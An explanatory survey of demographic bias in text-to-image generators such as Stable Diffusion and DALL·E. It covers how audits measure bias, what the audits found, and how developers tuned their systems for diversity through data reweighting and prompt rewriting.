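# Demographic bias in text-to-image models and the diversity tuning that followed

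## How image generators choose whom to show, and how bias is measured

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. If a user types "a firefighter", the model produces a figure with a skin tone, an apparent age and usually an apparent gender, although the prompt mentions none of them. From 2022 on, researchers generated such pictures in bulk and found that the figures followed stereotypes about who does which job, often more closely than real workforces do. Developers have altered training data, models and prompts to widen the range of people shown, and any such change counts as diversity tuning. Diversity tuning can make pictures of historical subjects inaccurate by showing a more varied group of people than the subject calls for.

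### From web captions to pictures

A text-to-image model learns from images paired with text. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe the largest public collection of such pairs at the time, with 5.85 billion. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the short description that a page stores in case the image cannot load. They then scored how well each image matched its text using CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into lists of numbers (embeddings) that are closer together when the two match. They discarded the poor matches, about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. No step in this filtering balanced the demographics of the people shown. They advised against using the data in deployed systems without careful study of the biases that might result.

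Stable Diffusion, the model that most audits examine, learned from subsets of this collection. Its method comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. One network first compresses each training image into a smaller grid of numbers. The training program adds random noise to the grid, and a second network, which also receives the caption in encoded form, has to predict the noise. Training lowers the average of the squared error

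‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise that the program added, z_t the noisy grid at noise level t, τ(y) the encoded caption and ε_θ the network's prediction. A caption reduces the error whenever it carries information about the picture. If most images captioned "nurse" show women, then a woman's features are a good bet for what lies under the noise, and the network comes to make that bet.

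*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) describes how the system generates a picture. A text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding. The network then starts from a grid of pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, with the embedding steering each step, and a decoder turns the finished grid into an image. Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a different kind of network and follow a straighter path from noise to image, but they too begin with noise and use encoded text to guide the result. They still produce stereotyped figures, according to *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026).

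Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt produces a different person each time. A single picture of a male engineer is therefore not evidence of bias, so auditors count across many images. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, generated 500 images for every combination of occupation and prompt wording. Auditors also need to vary the wording because it can change the result. In this study, "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

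### What the prompt leaves out

An underspecified prompt asks for a person without stating gender, race or age. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) point out in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that English grammar does not require a writer to give the gender of the people in a scene, so "a boss addressing workers" is a complete description. But a realistic picture of the boss has to show a face with some skin colour and apparent age. When the prompt doesn't specify these traits, the model relies on correlations in its training data. The model's demographic default is the mix of apparent gender, skin tone and age it produces across many such images.

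Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways to handle the gap between a vague prompt and a specific picture. A system could keep the picture as vague as the text, for example by drawing a stick figure or showing a boss from behind, or it could return a set of images varied enough to cover the different readings of the prompt. They expect the second to be more practical in general, but it leaves open which range of people the set should cover, and that question has no neutral answer.

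### Open and closed models

Anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers set during training, and researchers could search its training data. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in 2022 but kept its weights and training data private, although the outline of its design is public. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes a system, trained on about 650 million image–caption pairs, that converts the prompt into a CLIP image embedding and then generates a picture from that embedding.

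Auditors favoured Stable Diffusion because it was open. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, chose it because they could inspect every component. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, tested both Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, but they could reach DALL·E 2 only through OpenAI's servers. They therefore could not tell whether the company altered prompts before they reached the model (prompt rewriting) or whether the model stayed the same from one day to the next. As a result of this preference for Stable Diffusion, the best-documented results concern a model run on its own, while a commercial product may add filters and prompt changes. Stable Diffusion is not fully open either, because its early versions encode prompts with OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private. Seshadri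 and colleagues concede that they cannot separate out any bias that CLIP introduces.

### Three baselines

After counting the people in the generated images, an auditor can measure bias only by comparing the counts with a baseline distribution. Auditors use three baselines, which rest on different assumptions.

The simplest benchmark is equal shares. Seshadri and colleagues define bias as a departure from a 50–50 split between women and men, which assumes that a prompt that doesn't mention gender should produce each half the time, whatever the job or country. This benchmark needs no outside data, but it works poorly for race, because each group's fair share depends on how many groups the auditor lists.

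The second baseline is the real workforce, usually as reported by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It assumes that images should at least be no more skewed than the workforce, and that the American workforce is the right comparison. Bianchi and colleagues defend using American figures because the training data originated in the United States and models tend to reproduce American norms. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, use the same statistics but warn that matching the workforce does not make a model fair, because the workforce has its own biases. A match indicates only that the model has not made those biases worse.

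Auditors can compare generated images with the training data to find out whether the model has added a skew or passed one on. But it is hard to decide which training images correspond to a prompt, because web captions often state gender and audit prompts deliberately do not. Seshadri and colleagues found that women appeared in 25% of all training images of engineers, but in about 10% of those whose captions had no gender words. Women also appeared in 10% of the generated images, so the model had amplified the skew when compared with all the training images, but not when compared only with those whose captions had no gender words.

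In an invented example, women make up 30% of the workers in a job, 25% of the people in training images of that job, and 10% of the people a model generates for it. The last column of the table instead assumes that 28% of the people the model generates are women.

| Baseline | Women in the baseline | If 10% of generated figures are women | If 28% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points short | 22 points short |
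| Workforce | 30% | 20 points short | 2 points short |
| Training data | 25% | 15 points short | 3 points over |

At 10%, the choice of baseline affects only the size of the shortfall, but at 28% it determines whether there is a shortfall at all. The claim that a model amplifies bias is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline.

Bias amplification means a larger imbalance in the generated images than in the baseline. For amplification over the training data, Seshadri and colleagues use the formula

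A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and the training images. In the invented job, |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points. A positive result means that the generated images lie further from an even split than the training images do, and a negative one that they lie closer. With the workforce figure of 30 in place of T, the formula gives 20.

The absolute values let the formula work for jobs that skew toward either men or women, so training images with 75% women and generated images with 90% also give 15. But they also hide reversals. If the training images had 25% women and the generated ones 75%, A would be zero, even though the majority had changed from men to women. Seshadri and colleagues therefore leave out occupations whose skew changes direction. The 50 in the formula means that skew is still measured from equal shares, even when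 the training data is the baseline.

Auditors need another measure when there are more than two groups. The 2024 survey *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* lists mean absolute deviation, which averages the gaps between each group's share and its share in an unbiased distribution. Total variation distance is half the sum of the same gaps, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. When the invented job is compared with equal shares, both measures come to 40 points, or 0.40.

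### Labelling the figures

All of these calculations depend on counting how many of the figures are women. Luccioni and colleagues stress that a generated figure has no gender or ethnicity, so auditors record perceived gender, race and age, as assigned by a viewer or a classifier.

Researchers usually use human reviewers' labels as the reference. Naik and Nushi hired three online workers per image, accepted a label if at least two agreed, and excluded the image if all three differed. A majority vote can correct individual mistakes, but not a stereotype that the reviewers share, such as that short hair means a man. Human review is also slow and expensive for tens of thousands of images.

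Some audits classify skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to sort skin by how readily it burns or tans. It has six types, from I (the palest) to VI (the darkest). Reviewers of generated images use it as a colour chart, but six types are few for that purpose, and lighting can move a face from one type to the next. Other audits use the finer Monk scale or compute a tone from the colour of the pixels, but neither method corrects for lighting.

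Naik and Nushi describe race as a social construct based on hair texture and facial features as well as skin colour. People whom viewers would call Indian, Black or Latino can share a Fitzpatrick type. A model could therefore score better on the scale by darkening its figures' skin without changing any other feature.

Face classifiers label images at scale. FairFace is both a dataset of 108,501 photographs, labelled by gender, age and seven racial groups, and a network trained on it. DeepFace is a collection of older networks. CLIP can also label faces, because it sorts images into any categories a user types in. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports a comparison in which FairFace and CLIP both classified gender perfectly, but CLIP struggled with race while FairFace performed strongly.

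Modest classifier errors have a limited effect on measured gender skew. For the invented job with 10% women, a classifier that mislabels 7% of women and 7% of men would report 0.10 × 0.93 + 0.90 × 0.07, or 15.6% women. Equal error rates pull the measured share towards one half and so understate the skew. Errors that fall mostly on one gender could exaggerate it, but they would have to be large. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports distances of 0.23 to 0.81 between the racial mix of generated faces and that of the reference population, and classifier error would have to be similarly large to account for them.

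A more serious worry is that FairFace is hard to check on the groups that models rarely generate, whose absence an audit is supposed to detect. When Naik and Nushi compared FairFace with their human reviewers across occupations, the two agreed almost perfectly on the shares of women (correlations of 0.99 and 1) and nearly as well on the shares of Black figures. They could not meaningfully measure agreement for people under 18 or over 60, or for any racial group except Black and white, because the models had generated too few of them.

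Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP differently. They fed it photographs from the Chicago Face Dataset, whose subjects had stated their own gender and race, and averaged the embeddings for each group. Each generated face then received the label of the nearest average. The method has no "none of these" option, so if the only averages are for white, Black and Asian faces, a figure whom viewers would see as Latino is assigned to one of those three groups. CLIP is also part of Stable Diffusion, so it may share the biases it is being used to measure. Bianchi and colleagues regard this as a merit because they want to know how the model itself represents the image, but it makes the result weaker evidence of what a human viewer would see.

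Luccioni and colleagues tried to measure bias without labelling the people in the images by gender or race. They generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts that combined four gender phrases, including "non-binary person", with 17 phrases for ethnicity. An algorithm grouped these images by visual similarity into 24 clusters. The researchers then generated pictures of 146 professions and matched each picture to its closest cluster, such as the one in which most images came from prompts for white men. Interpreting a cluster still depends on gender and ethnic categories, however, because a reader has to check which prompts produced its images. The models also generated the reference images, which may therefore contain stereotypes of, say, Black women.

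Most audits sort figures only into women and men. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers and found that only six covered more than two genders. Adding a third label would not fix this by itself, since Seshadri and colleagues note that guessing from appearance who is non-binary risks misrepresenting them. Audits also commonly filter out figures that are hard to classify. Seshadri and colleagues kept only faces to which CLIP assigned a gender with at least 90% probability. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark that labels images with a vision-language model tuned on FairFace data, discards a figure if the model repeatedly fails to label it. The published percentages therefore leave out figures of ambiguous appearance. Prompts, baselines and labels all vary from study to study, and Wan and colleagues found no common framework for measuring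 bias, so percentages from different audits can seldom be compared directly.

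## What outside audits found

The first large audits used prompts that specified little more than a face. Bianchi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "a photo of the face of" followed by one of ten descriptions or ten occupations, and generated 100 images for each. No prompt mentioned gender or race. "An attractive person" produced faces close to a white ideal, with features such as pale skin and blue eyes. "A poor person" and "a thug" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown-skinned men with dark beards. For these descriptions, the researchers printed and described random samples but did not count the results.

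One audit used CLIP-based labels to count the people in images generated for different occupations. It labeled 99% of the software developers as white, while 56% of American software developers identify as white. It labeled every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as a woman. American cooks are more likely than chefs to identify as white, but the model's cooks were mostly non-white and its chefs mostly white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, so the images followed the prestige of the jobs rather than their real demographics.

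None of the 100 images for the nurse prompt showed a man, so the true share of male nurses for that prompt is probably below 3%. The ten jobs are not a fair sample of all work, because Bianchi and colleagues set out to show striking cases and chose several jobs for their unbalanced workforces.

They also tried to correct the stereotypes by rewording the prompts, which worked for some prompts but not others. Adding "from diverse cultures" made the software developers and flight attendants more varied, but it had little effect on "a terrorist" or "an exotic person". "A white poor person" still mostly produced dark-skinned faces, some of them with blue eyes. When they asked for an African man and his mansion, the model drew a simple hut or a broken-down building.

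### From ten jobs to a thousand

Luccioni and colleagues generated images with the prompt "photo portrait of a" followed by the name of each of 146 professions from American labour statistics. A captioning program described each picture, and they counted the captions that mentioned a woman or a man. Women accounted for 38% of these mentions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2. In the labour data, women average 47% across the same professions. A second program, which answered a question about the person's appearance, gave similar figures of 38%, 31% and 22%. This agreement is only partly reassuring because both programs learned from the same collection of captioned photographs.

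A pattern not visible in the averages appears when the professions are ranked by their real share of women and split into fifths. For this analysis, the researchers counted the pictures that fell into their clusters of similar-looking images associated with the word "woman".

| Professions, by share of women | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
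| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

In Stable Diffusion 1.4's images, the share of women was close to that of the real workforce in the most gender-segregated jobs but too low in mixed ones. On average, the model did not exaggerate the share of women in female-dominated jobs, although a few of the roughly thirty jobs in that average, such as nursing, could still have reached 100%. DALL·E 2 showed too few women in every group of jobs. The share of its images in clusters associated with Black people stayed between 3% and 6% across jobs, even in the one-fifth of professions where Black workers make up 22% of the workforce.

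In June 2023, Bloomberg's Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass published *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse*, an analysis of Stable Diffusion. They generated 300 faces for each of 14 jobs, half of them well paid and half low-paid, and for the words "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". They judged gender by eye. According to *Stable Biases*, a summary by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, women made up 3% of the generated judges, compared with 34% of judges in the United States, and 7% of the doctors, compared with 39%. Only one generated engineer was a woman, while women make up 14% of American engineers. The model overrepresented women in four jobs, all low-paid: cashier, dishwasher, housekeeper and social worker.

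Bass conceded in Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023) that this was "not a perfect comparison", since the training images come from all over the world and the labour figures only from the United States. The 31-point gap for judges is probably too large for that to explain. The reporters also averaged the colour of the skin pixels and sorted the result into six tones. More than 80% of the inmates and more than half of the drug dealers fell into the three darkest. These results are harder to interpret because labour and prison statistics record race, which, as the reporters pointed out, is not the same as skin colour. The figures are therefore good evidence that the model links crime with dark skin, but they don't reliably show how far it departs from any real population.

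Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) covered the most occupations, in *Bias in Generative AI*. They asked three image generators for "a portrait of" each of 1,016 occupations and obtained about 8,000 images. Women made up 23% of the people from Midjourney, 35% from Stable Diffusion and 42% from DALL·E 2, compared with 46.8% of American workers. Black people made up 9%, 5% and 2% respectively, compared with 12.6% of American workers. More than half of the people in the Stable Diffusion images looked Asian, but the team had used Realistic Vision, a version that other developers had trained further, so its results are weak evidence about Stable Diffusion in general.

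Zhou and colleagues also collected the first ten Google images for each occupation and found 44.5% women, statistically indistinguishable from women's share of the workforce. They took this as a sign that pictures on the web are not the source of the gender skew. That inference is weak because a search engine's top results are a ranked selection, while the models were trained on a far larger and messier collection.

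### Does the model exaggerate its training data?

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 adds to the skew of its training images for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they compared 500 training images whose captions named the job with images the model generated from four prompt wordings. On average, the generated images were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than the training images.

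Most of this gap came from the captions. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions included a gender word for 68% of the training images of female mechanics, but only 30% of those of male mechanics. Audit prompts contain no gender words, so they more closely match the captions that don't mention gender. Among training images of engineers, women appeared in 40% of those with captions that mentioned gender and 10% of the rest.

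When the researchers left out gendered captions, the average amplification fell to 8.66 points. When they instead chose the captions most similar in wording to the prompts, it fell to 6.76, and with both steps it fell to 4.35. When they used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68. The model therefore reproduced its data fairly closely when prompted with the kind of text it was trained on.

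Some amplification remains unexplained after both corrections, and the amount depends on the prompt's wording. It was 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" but only 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of", which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This study is evidence against the claim that Stable Diffusion greatly exaggerates the bias in its training data. It does not refute the claim that the pictures are more skewed than the workforce, because that comparison measures the combined effect of the data and the model. For example, women make up 10% of the engineers the model generates, which shows no amplification relative to the matched captions. But relative to Bloomberg's figure of 14% women among American engineers, the same formula gives an amplification of |10 − 50| − |14 − 50| = 4 points.

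The remedy depends on where the skew comes from. If it is already in the captioned images used for training, developers can change that data. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the training captions to read more like users' prompts.

### The disagreement over DALL·E

Bianchi and colleagues also looked at DALL·E 2. They reported that its pictures of occupations showed a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features, and credited OpenAI's "guardrails". That impression is hard to reconcile with the figures from Luccioni and colleagues, who found that DALL·E 2's images skewed the most male of the three systems they studied. Bianchi and colleagues still found other stereotypes in DALL·E 2's images. For example, a request for a disabled woman leading a meeting produced a visibly disabled woman listening to someone else.

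The two teams may have tested different systems with the same name. Luccioni and colleagues sent their prompts through the API, OpenAI's interface for programmers. Bianchi and colleagues took their examples from the "first page of results", which suggests they used the public website, though they do not say how they accessed the model. In July 2022, OpenAI had announced a change to diversify its images of people. If that change applied on the website but not in the API, both teams' observations could be correct, but neither team tested this.

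Bianchi and colleagues published no counts for DALL·E 2, and a page of images with one woman among several men can look varied while being mostly male. Zhou and colleagues counted 42% women, about twice the figure from Luccioni and colleagues. The two counts largely agree on race, with very few Black people in either. The varied skin tones in the audit by Bianchi and colleagues therefore seem to reflect the examples on the page, or the website, more than DALL·E 2 in general.

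Audits of its successor, DALL·E 3, disagree even more. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) requested images of Finnish occupations through ChatGPT in spring 2024 and got 272 men and 39 women. Even in jobs where over 90% of Finnish workers are women, fewer than half of the figures were women. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found that DALL·E 3 was close to gender parity and was the only one of five models for which fewer than half of the figures were white. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, a pilot with ten images per job, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) got mostly women, including seven of ten chief executives, and mostly Asian faces.

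| Audit | System | Access | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and colleagues | DALL·E 2 | API | 20% |
| Zhou and colleagues | DALL·E 2 | Not stated | 42% |
| Leppälampi and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | ChatGPT | 13% |
| Klassert and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | Not stated | About half |
| Raza and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | API | 64% |

The choice of jobs explains only part of this spread. Raza and colleagues tested only five occupations, while Leppälampi and colleagues tested about 85, chosen to cover the range from men's to women's work. Results from a closed system can also change with the access route, the date and any hidden rewriting of the prompt. A percentage for "DALL·E 3" therefore describes only the results one team got through its own access at one time.

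Leppälampi and colleagues prompted Ideogram, another commercial generator, with the same occupations, and 53% of the people it depicted were women. Its share of women ran from 98% in women's occupations to 8% in men's. The share fell within the Finnish range for all five groups of jobs, so a strong male skew is evidently avoidable.

The audits agree more on age. Zhou and colleagues found that men looked older than women in all three systems they tested, and that women smiled more. In the Ideogram images, 45% of the men and 19% of the women had wrinkles or grey hair. In the DALL·E 3 images, 22% of the men and one woman did. A system can produce the right number of women and still make nearly all of them look young.

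### Do newer models default to men?

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female. They used five prompt wordings for each occupation and generated 20 images per prompt with each model, 8,000 in total, then labelled gender with DeepFace. Men made up 77.0% of the figures from version 1.5, 77.3% from version 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In the American workforce, men's average share of these occupations is close to half.

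That much fits the earlier audits, but surprisingly, 57.6% of the figures in the ten historically female jobs were men. Nurses were still mostly women, but 35% to 42% were men, whereas Bianchi and colleagues had found none. Women made up 22% of the social workers that version 2.1 produced, compared with 82% in the workforce. Bloomberg's reporters, judging by eye, had found a higher share of women among Stable Diffusion's social workers than in the real workforce.

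Wording could account for part of the conflict. Bianchi and colleagues asked for a face, while Gupta and Brown also asked for people "at work" or "in a workplace setting". In version 1.5, the standard deviation in the share of men across wordings averaged 9.6 points, and it was larger for the female jobs. But Bianchi and colleagues also tried several wordings and reported similar results with all of them.

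Classifier error might explain why some nurses were labeled as men. Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace with a setting that returns a label even when the program finds no face, so a small or turned figure is still labeled a man or a woman. If every nurse were really a woman, DeepFace would have to mistake about 40% of women for men. That error rate for women throughout the study would have produced about eight wrong labels in a sample of 50 images. One of the two researchers checked 50 images by eye and disagreed with two labels. The check was small and had a single reviewer, but it is evidence against classifier error as the whole explanation.

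Gupta and Brown ran all four models at 512 × 512 pixels to fit a consumer graphics card, which may have affected their comparison between generations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were designed for that size, but SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were designed for 1024 × 1024. The finding that SDXL's images skew the most male of the four may therefore not hold at its normal size. Image size cannot explain the male nurses from version 1.5, which ran at its intended size and is the most similar of the four to the model that Bianchi and colleagues tested.

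Raza and colleagues offer a useful cross-check because they generated larger images and had people label them. All ten nurses they generated with SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, were women. If 40% of the model's nurses were men, as Gupta and Brown found for SDXL, a set of ten would be all women about once in 165 attempts. The nurses from FLUX, Google's Imagen 4 and xAI's Grok-2 were also all women.

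The audits provide good evidence that, across occupations as a whole, Stable Diffusion shows a smaller share of women than the workforce has. The stronger claim, that its images show mostly men even in jobs held mostly by women, rests on one audit and conflicts with several others. Gupta and Brown have published their code and settings, so another team could regenerate the images of nurses and social workers and count the men and women by hand.

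*BiasIG* is more favourable to newer models. It covers eight open models and finds that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 are relatively balanced by sex but still skewed by race. It also gives SDXL a better overall score than version 1.5, the reverse of Gupta and Brown's ranking. But its scoring is lenient. It scores the similarity of two distributions as ½(cos θ + 1), where θ is the angle between them as vectors. If a model showed only men in a job that is half female, the cosine would be 0.71 and the score 85 out of 100. The eight models score between 82 and 89 overall, so these scores alone are weak evidence that the models are balanced.

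For the prompt "an attractive person", 79% of the figures from version 1.5 were white, compared with between 92% and 100% of those from four newer models. If anything, the ideal that Bianchi and colleagues described in 2022 had become more uniform.

Klassert and colleagues generated 21,140 images from five models, using prompts in English and German. With English prompts, 86% of the figures in construction and maintenance were men. But the researchers found no amplification when they compared the German results with German employment statistics. Some of the German prompts used the feminine form of the job title, which specifies a woman. If those images were included in the comparison, they would have narrowed the gap. Language also affected race, with the share of white figures from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rising from 68% with English prompts to 97% with German ones.

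### Closed models in 2026

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they stood in late January 2026. The prompts specified only "a person", "a human being", "an individual" or "someone", and each system produced 400 images per prompt. Google's model produced more women than men and OpenAI's produced more men than women, while over 96% of the figures from both were white. Because the prompts named no occupation, the results can't be compared with workforce data, but 96% is far above the white share of either the world or the US population.

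There is less evidence on how closed models depict occupations. Gupta and Brown generated 100 images across five jobs with GPT-image-1, an earlier OpenAI model. About 70% showed men, compared with 84% for the open models. All 20 construction workers were men, as were 16 of 20 programmers. With only 20 images per job and one prompt wording, the share of men in each job is uncertain by up to about 20 percentage points.

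Raza and colleagues tested Imagen 4 and Grok-2 with plain prompts, then added an instruction to show diverse people. With the instruction, the software engineers depicted went from all men in both models to 90% women in Imagen 4 and all women in Grok-2. Grok-2's chief executives also went from all men to all women, and the share of its software engineers who were white fell from 90% to zero.

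## What developers found in their own systems and changed

OpenAI reported demographic bias in DALL·E 2 seven months before Bianchi and colleagues published their audit. In April 2022 it opened the model to a small group of users and released a document on the model's risks, with sample images that showed builders as men and flight attendants as women. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reprinted some of these samples.

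Vox reported that in February OpenAI had asked 23 outside researchers to "red team" the model, or search it for flaws. Their tests and OpenAI's own showed that it tended to depict white men by default, sexualized women and reinforced racial stereotypes, according to WIRED. The red team recommended a limited release, and only about 400 people had access at first. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that nobody had "a great, foolproof answer" to bias, and that much of the work for now was being open with users about it.

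### How a safety filter removed women

OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data so that the model would not learn to produce them. To test the filter, it trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. OpenAI reported in a 2022 post about the training data that the filtered copy produced less explicit content, as intended, but also showed fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more men than women, and the filtered copy produced almost only men.

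OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may show women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and the programs that flagged sexual images may have been biased. OpenAI deliberately made these programs overcautious, and they removed about 5% of all the images, most of which broke no rule.

To measure the effect across the whole dataset, OpenAI counted words in the captions. The filter had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to 47.8% of their combined uses. A shift that small can't explain an almost all-male set of chief executives. Either the filter removed far more women from pictures of executives than from the rest of the data, or the model exaggerated the change. OpenAI published no counts for the "ceo" images, so it is hard to tell which.

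OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more influence in training. It explained the method with a hypothetical dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures are cats. Doubling the training error on every dog picture makes the model learn as though each one appeared twice, which restores the balance.

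With real images nobody knows in advance which kinds the filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the full and the filtered data, and had it estimate which of the two each image came from. The weight of an image x is

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Images like it are four times as common in the full data as in the filtered data, so each one that remains has to count four times. In the pets example, dogs are half of the full data and a third of the filtered data, so their weight is 1.5, while cats get 0.75, and each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

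OpenAI kept the classifier weak so that it would learn only broad categories, such as pictures of women. A powerful one could have learned the filter's exact rule, and it would then have given all the remaining images about the same weight, since they had all passed the filter.

After the reweighting, the words "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original frequency, and the filtered copy of GLIDE behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had gone wrong. But the unfiltered copy already produced more male than female chief executives. The reweighting removed only the bias the filter had added, and OpenAI left the bias in the original data for later work.

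### Hidden words in the prompt

On 18 July 2022 OpenAI went further, announcing a technique that would make results "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population" when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. World population is a different baseline from the three that auditors use. It implies that about half of the firefighters pictured should be women, a much larger share than in the actual job.

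After the change, users in OpenAI's internal evaluation were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the rate before or after the change. The earlier rate must have been about 8% or less, since the later one cannot exceed 100%, but the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

OpenAI also did not explain how the technique worked, except to say that it operated "at the system level", but users worked it out within days. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) describes tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, who entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man above the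 caption "BLACK MALE". The simplest explanation is that the system had added these words to the end of the prompt, and the model drew them as the sign's text. Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless the prompt does.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and a gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". The company declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests. With those weights, about half of DALL·E 2's figures should have been women. Luccioni and colleagues counted 20%, which suggests that the change did not reach the API.

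Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the technique "a sticking plaster" because it did not address the underlying problem. The technique did not change the model and could affect only prompts about people. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL·E 2 still produced scenes of poverty for prompts that mentioned Africa, and that its images for prompts that named no country looked most like North America.

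### Prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3

With DALL·E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI made prompt rewriting a routine and visible part of the product. When a user asks ChatGPT for an image, its language model writes a longer, more detailed prompt, and the image model receives only that prompt. OpenAI used this step for diversity tuning, as described in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks and safeguards.

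OpenAI had given an early version to a small number of trial users on ChatGPT and Discord. The people in the images they requested were mainly white, young and female. OpenAI presented this as the model's default, but some users had presumably asked for young women, so the finding reflects both the model's defaults and the users' requests.

In response, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system instructions, the text the language model receives before every conversation, so that it would add varied descriptions of people when a prompt lacked them. Given "A portrait of a veterinarian", for example, ChatGPT wrote several detailed scenes, each with a different person.

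OpenAI compared this with a more elaborate design, in which a second language model rewrote the prompt again. OpenAI scored each version on how well that version followed the company's guidelines. It tested whether the system altered the prompts it should have, and which races and genders it added.

| Second rewriting model | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (released) |
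| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI warned that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Tuning the instructions alone added 3.2 points, while a second model added between 10 and 13. OpenAI released the version with tuned instructions and no second model, citing speed, performance and user experience, and so gave up most of the measured improvement. The scores also measure the prompts more than the images, so they don't show how much the mix of people in the images changed.

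OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning and carry its own biases, and that users may not want it. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. A request about tiny potato kings came back with "a middle-aged Filipino man" and a young white woman standing among the potato citizens. One word can also alter more than the person it describes. Adding "Japanese" to a prompt about an elderly man reading in a park changed the park as well. In another test, describing a guitarist as Asian made the violinist beside him look Asian too, but "African" did not have the same effect.

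OpenAI also conceded that its mix of people might not match the population of "every, or even any" culture or region. By then it seems to have dropped world population as the target. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts that Derek Leben extracted ChatGPT's instructions in December 2023 and published an account of them with Vincent Conitzer. The instructions told ChatGPT to state each person's gender and ancestry, and to choose among the listed ancestries with "EQUAL probability", which is the equal-shares baseline. A chatbot can misreport its own instructions, but these fit what OpenAI had described two months earlier. Leben and Conitzer reported that the rule was gone by January 2024.

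That month, one user complained in a developer forum that a request about a child named Kate cooking with friends had been rewritten to give the children five different ethnicities. Popular AI cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images by writing prompts. They did better with DALL·E 3 than with DALL·E 2, but automatic prompt rewriting cut that advantage by 58%. The experiment did not separate demographic additions from other changes, so it didn't measure how much of that loss came from diversity tuning.

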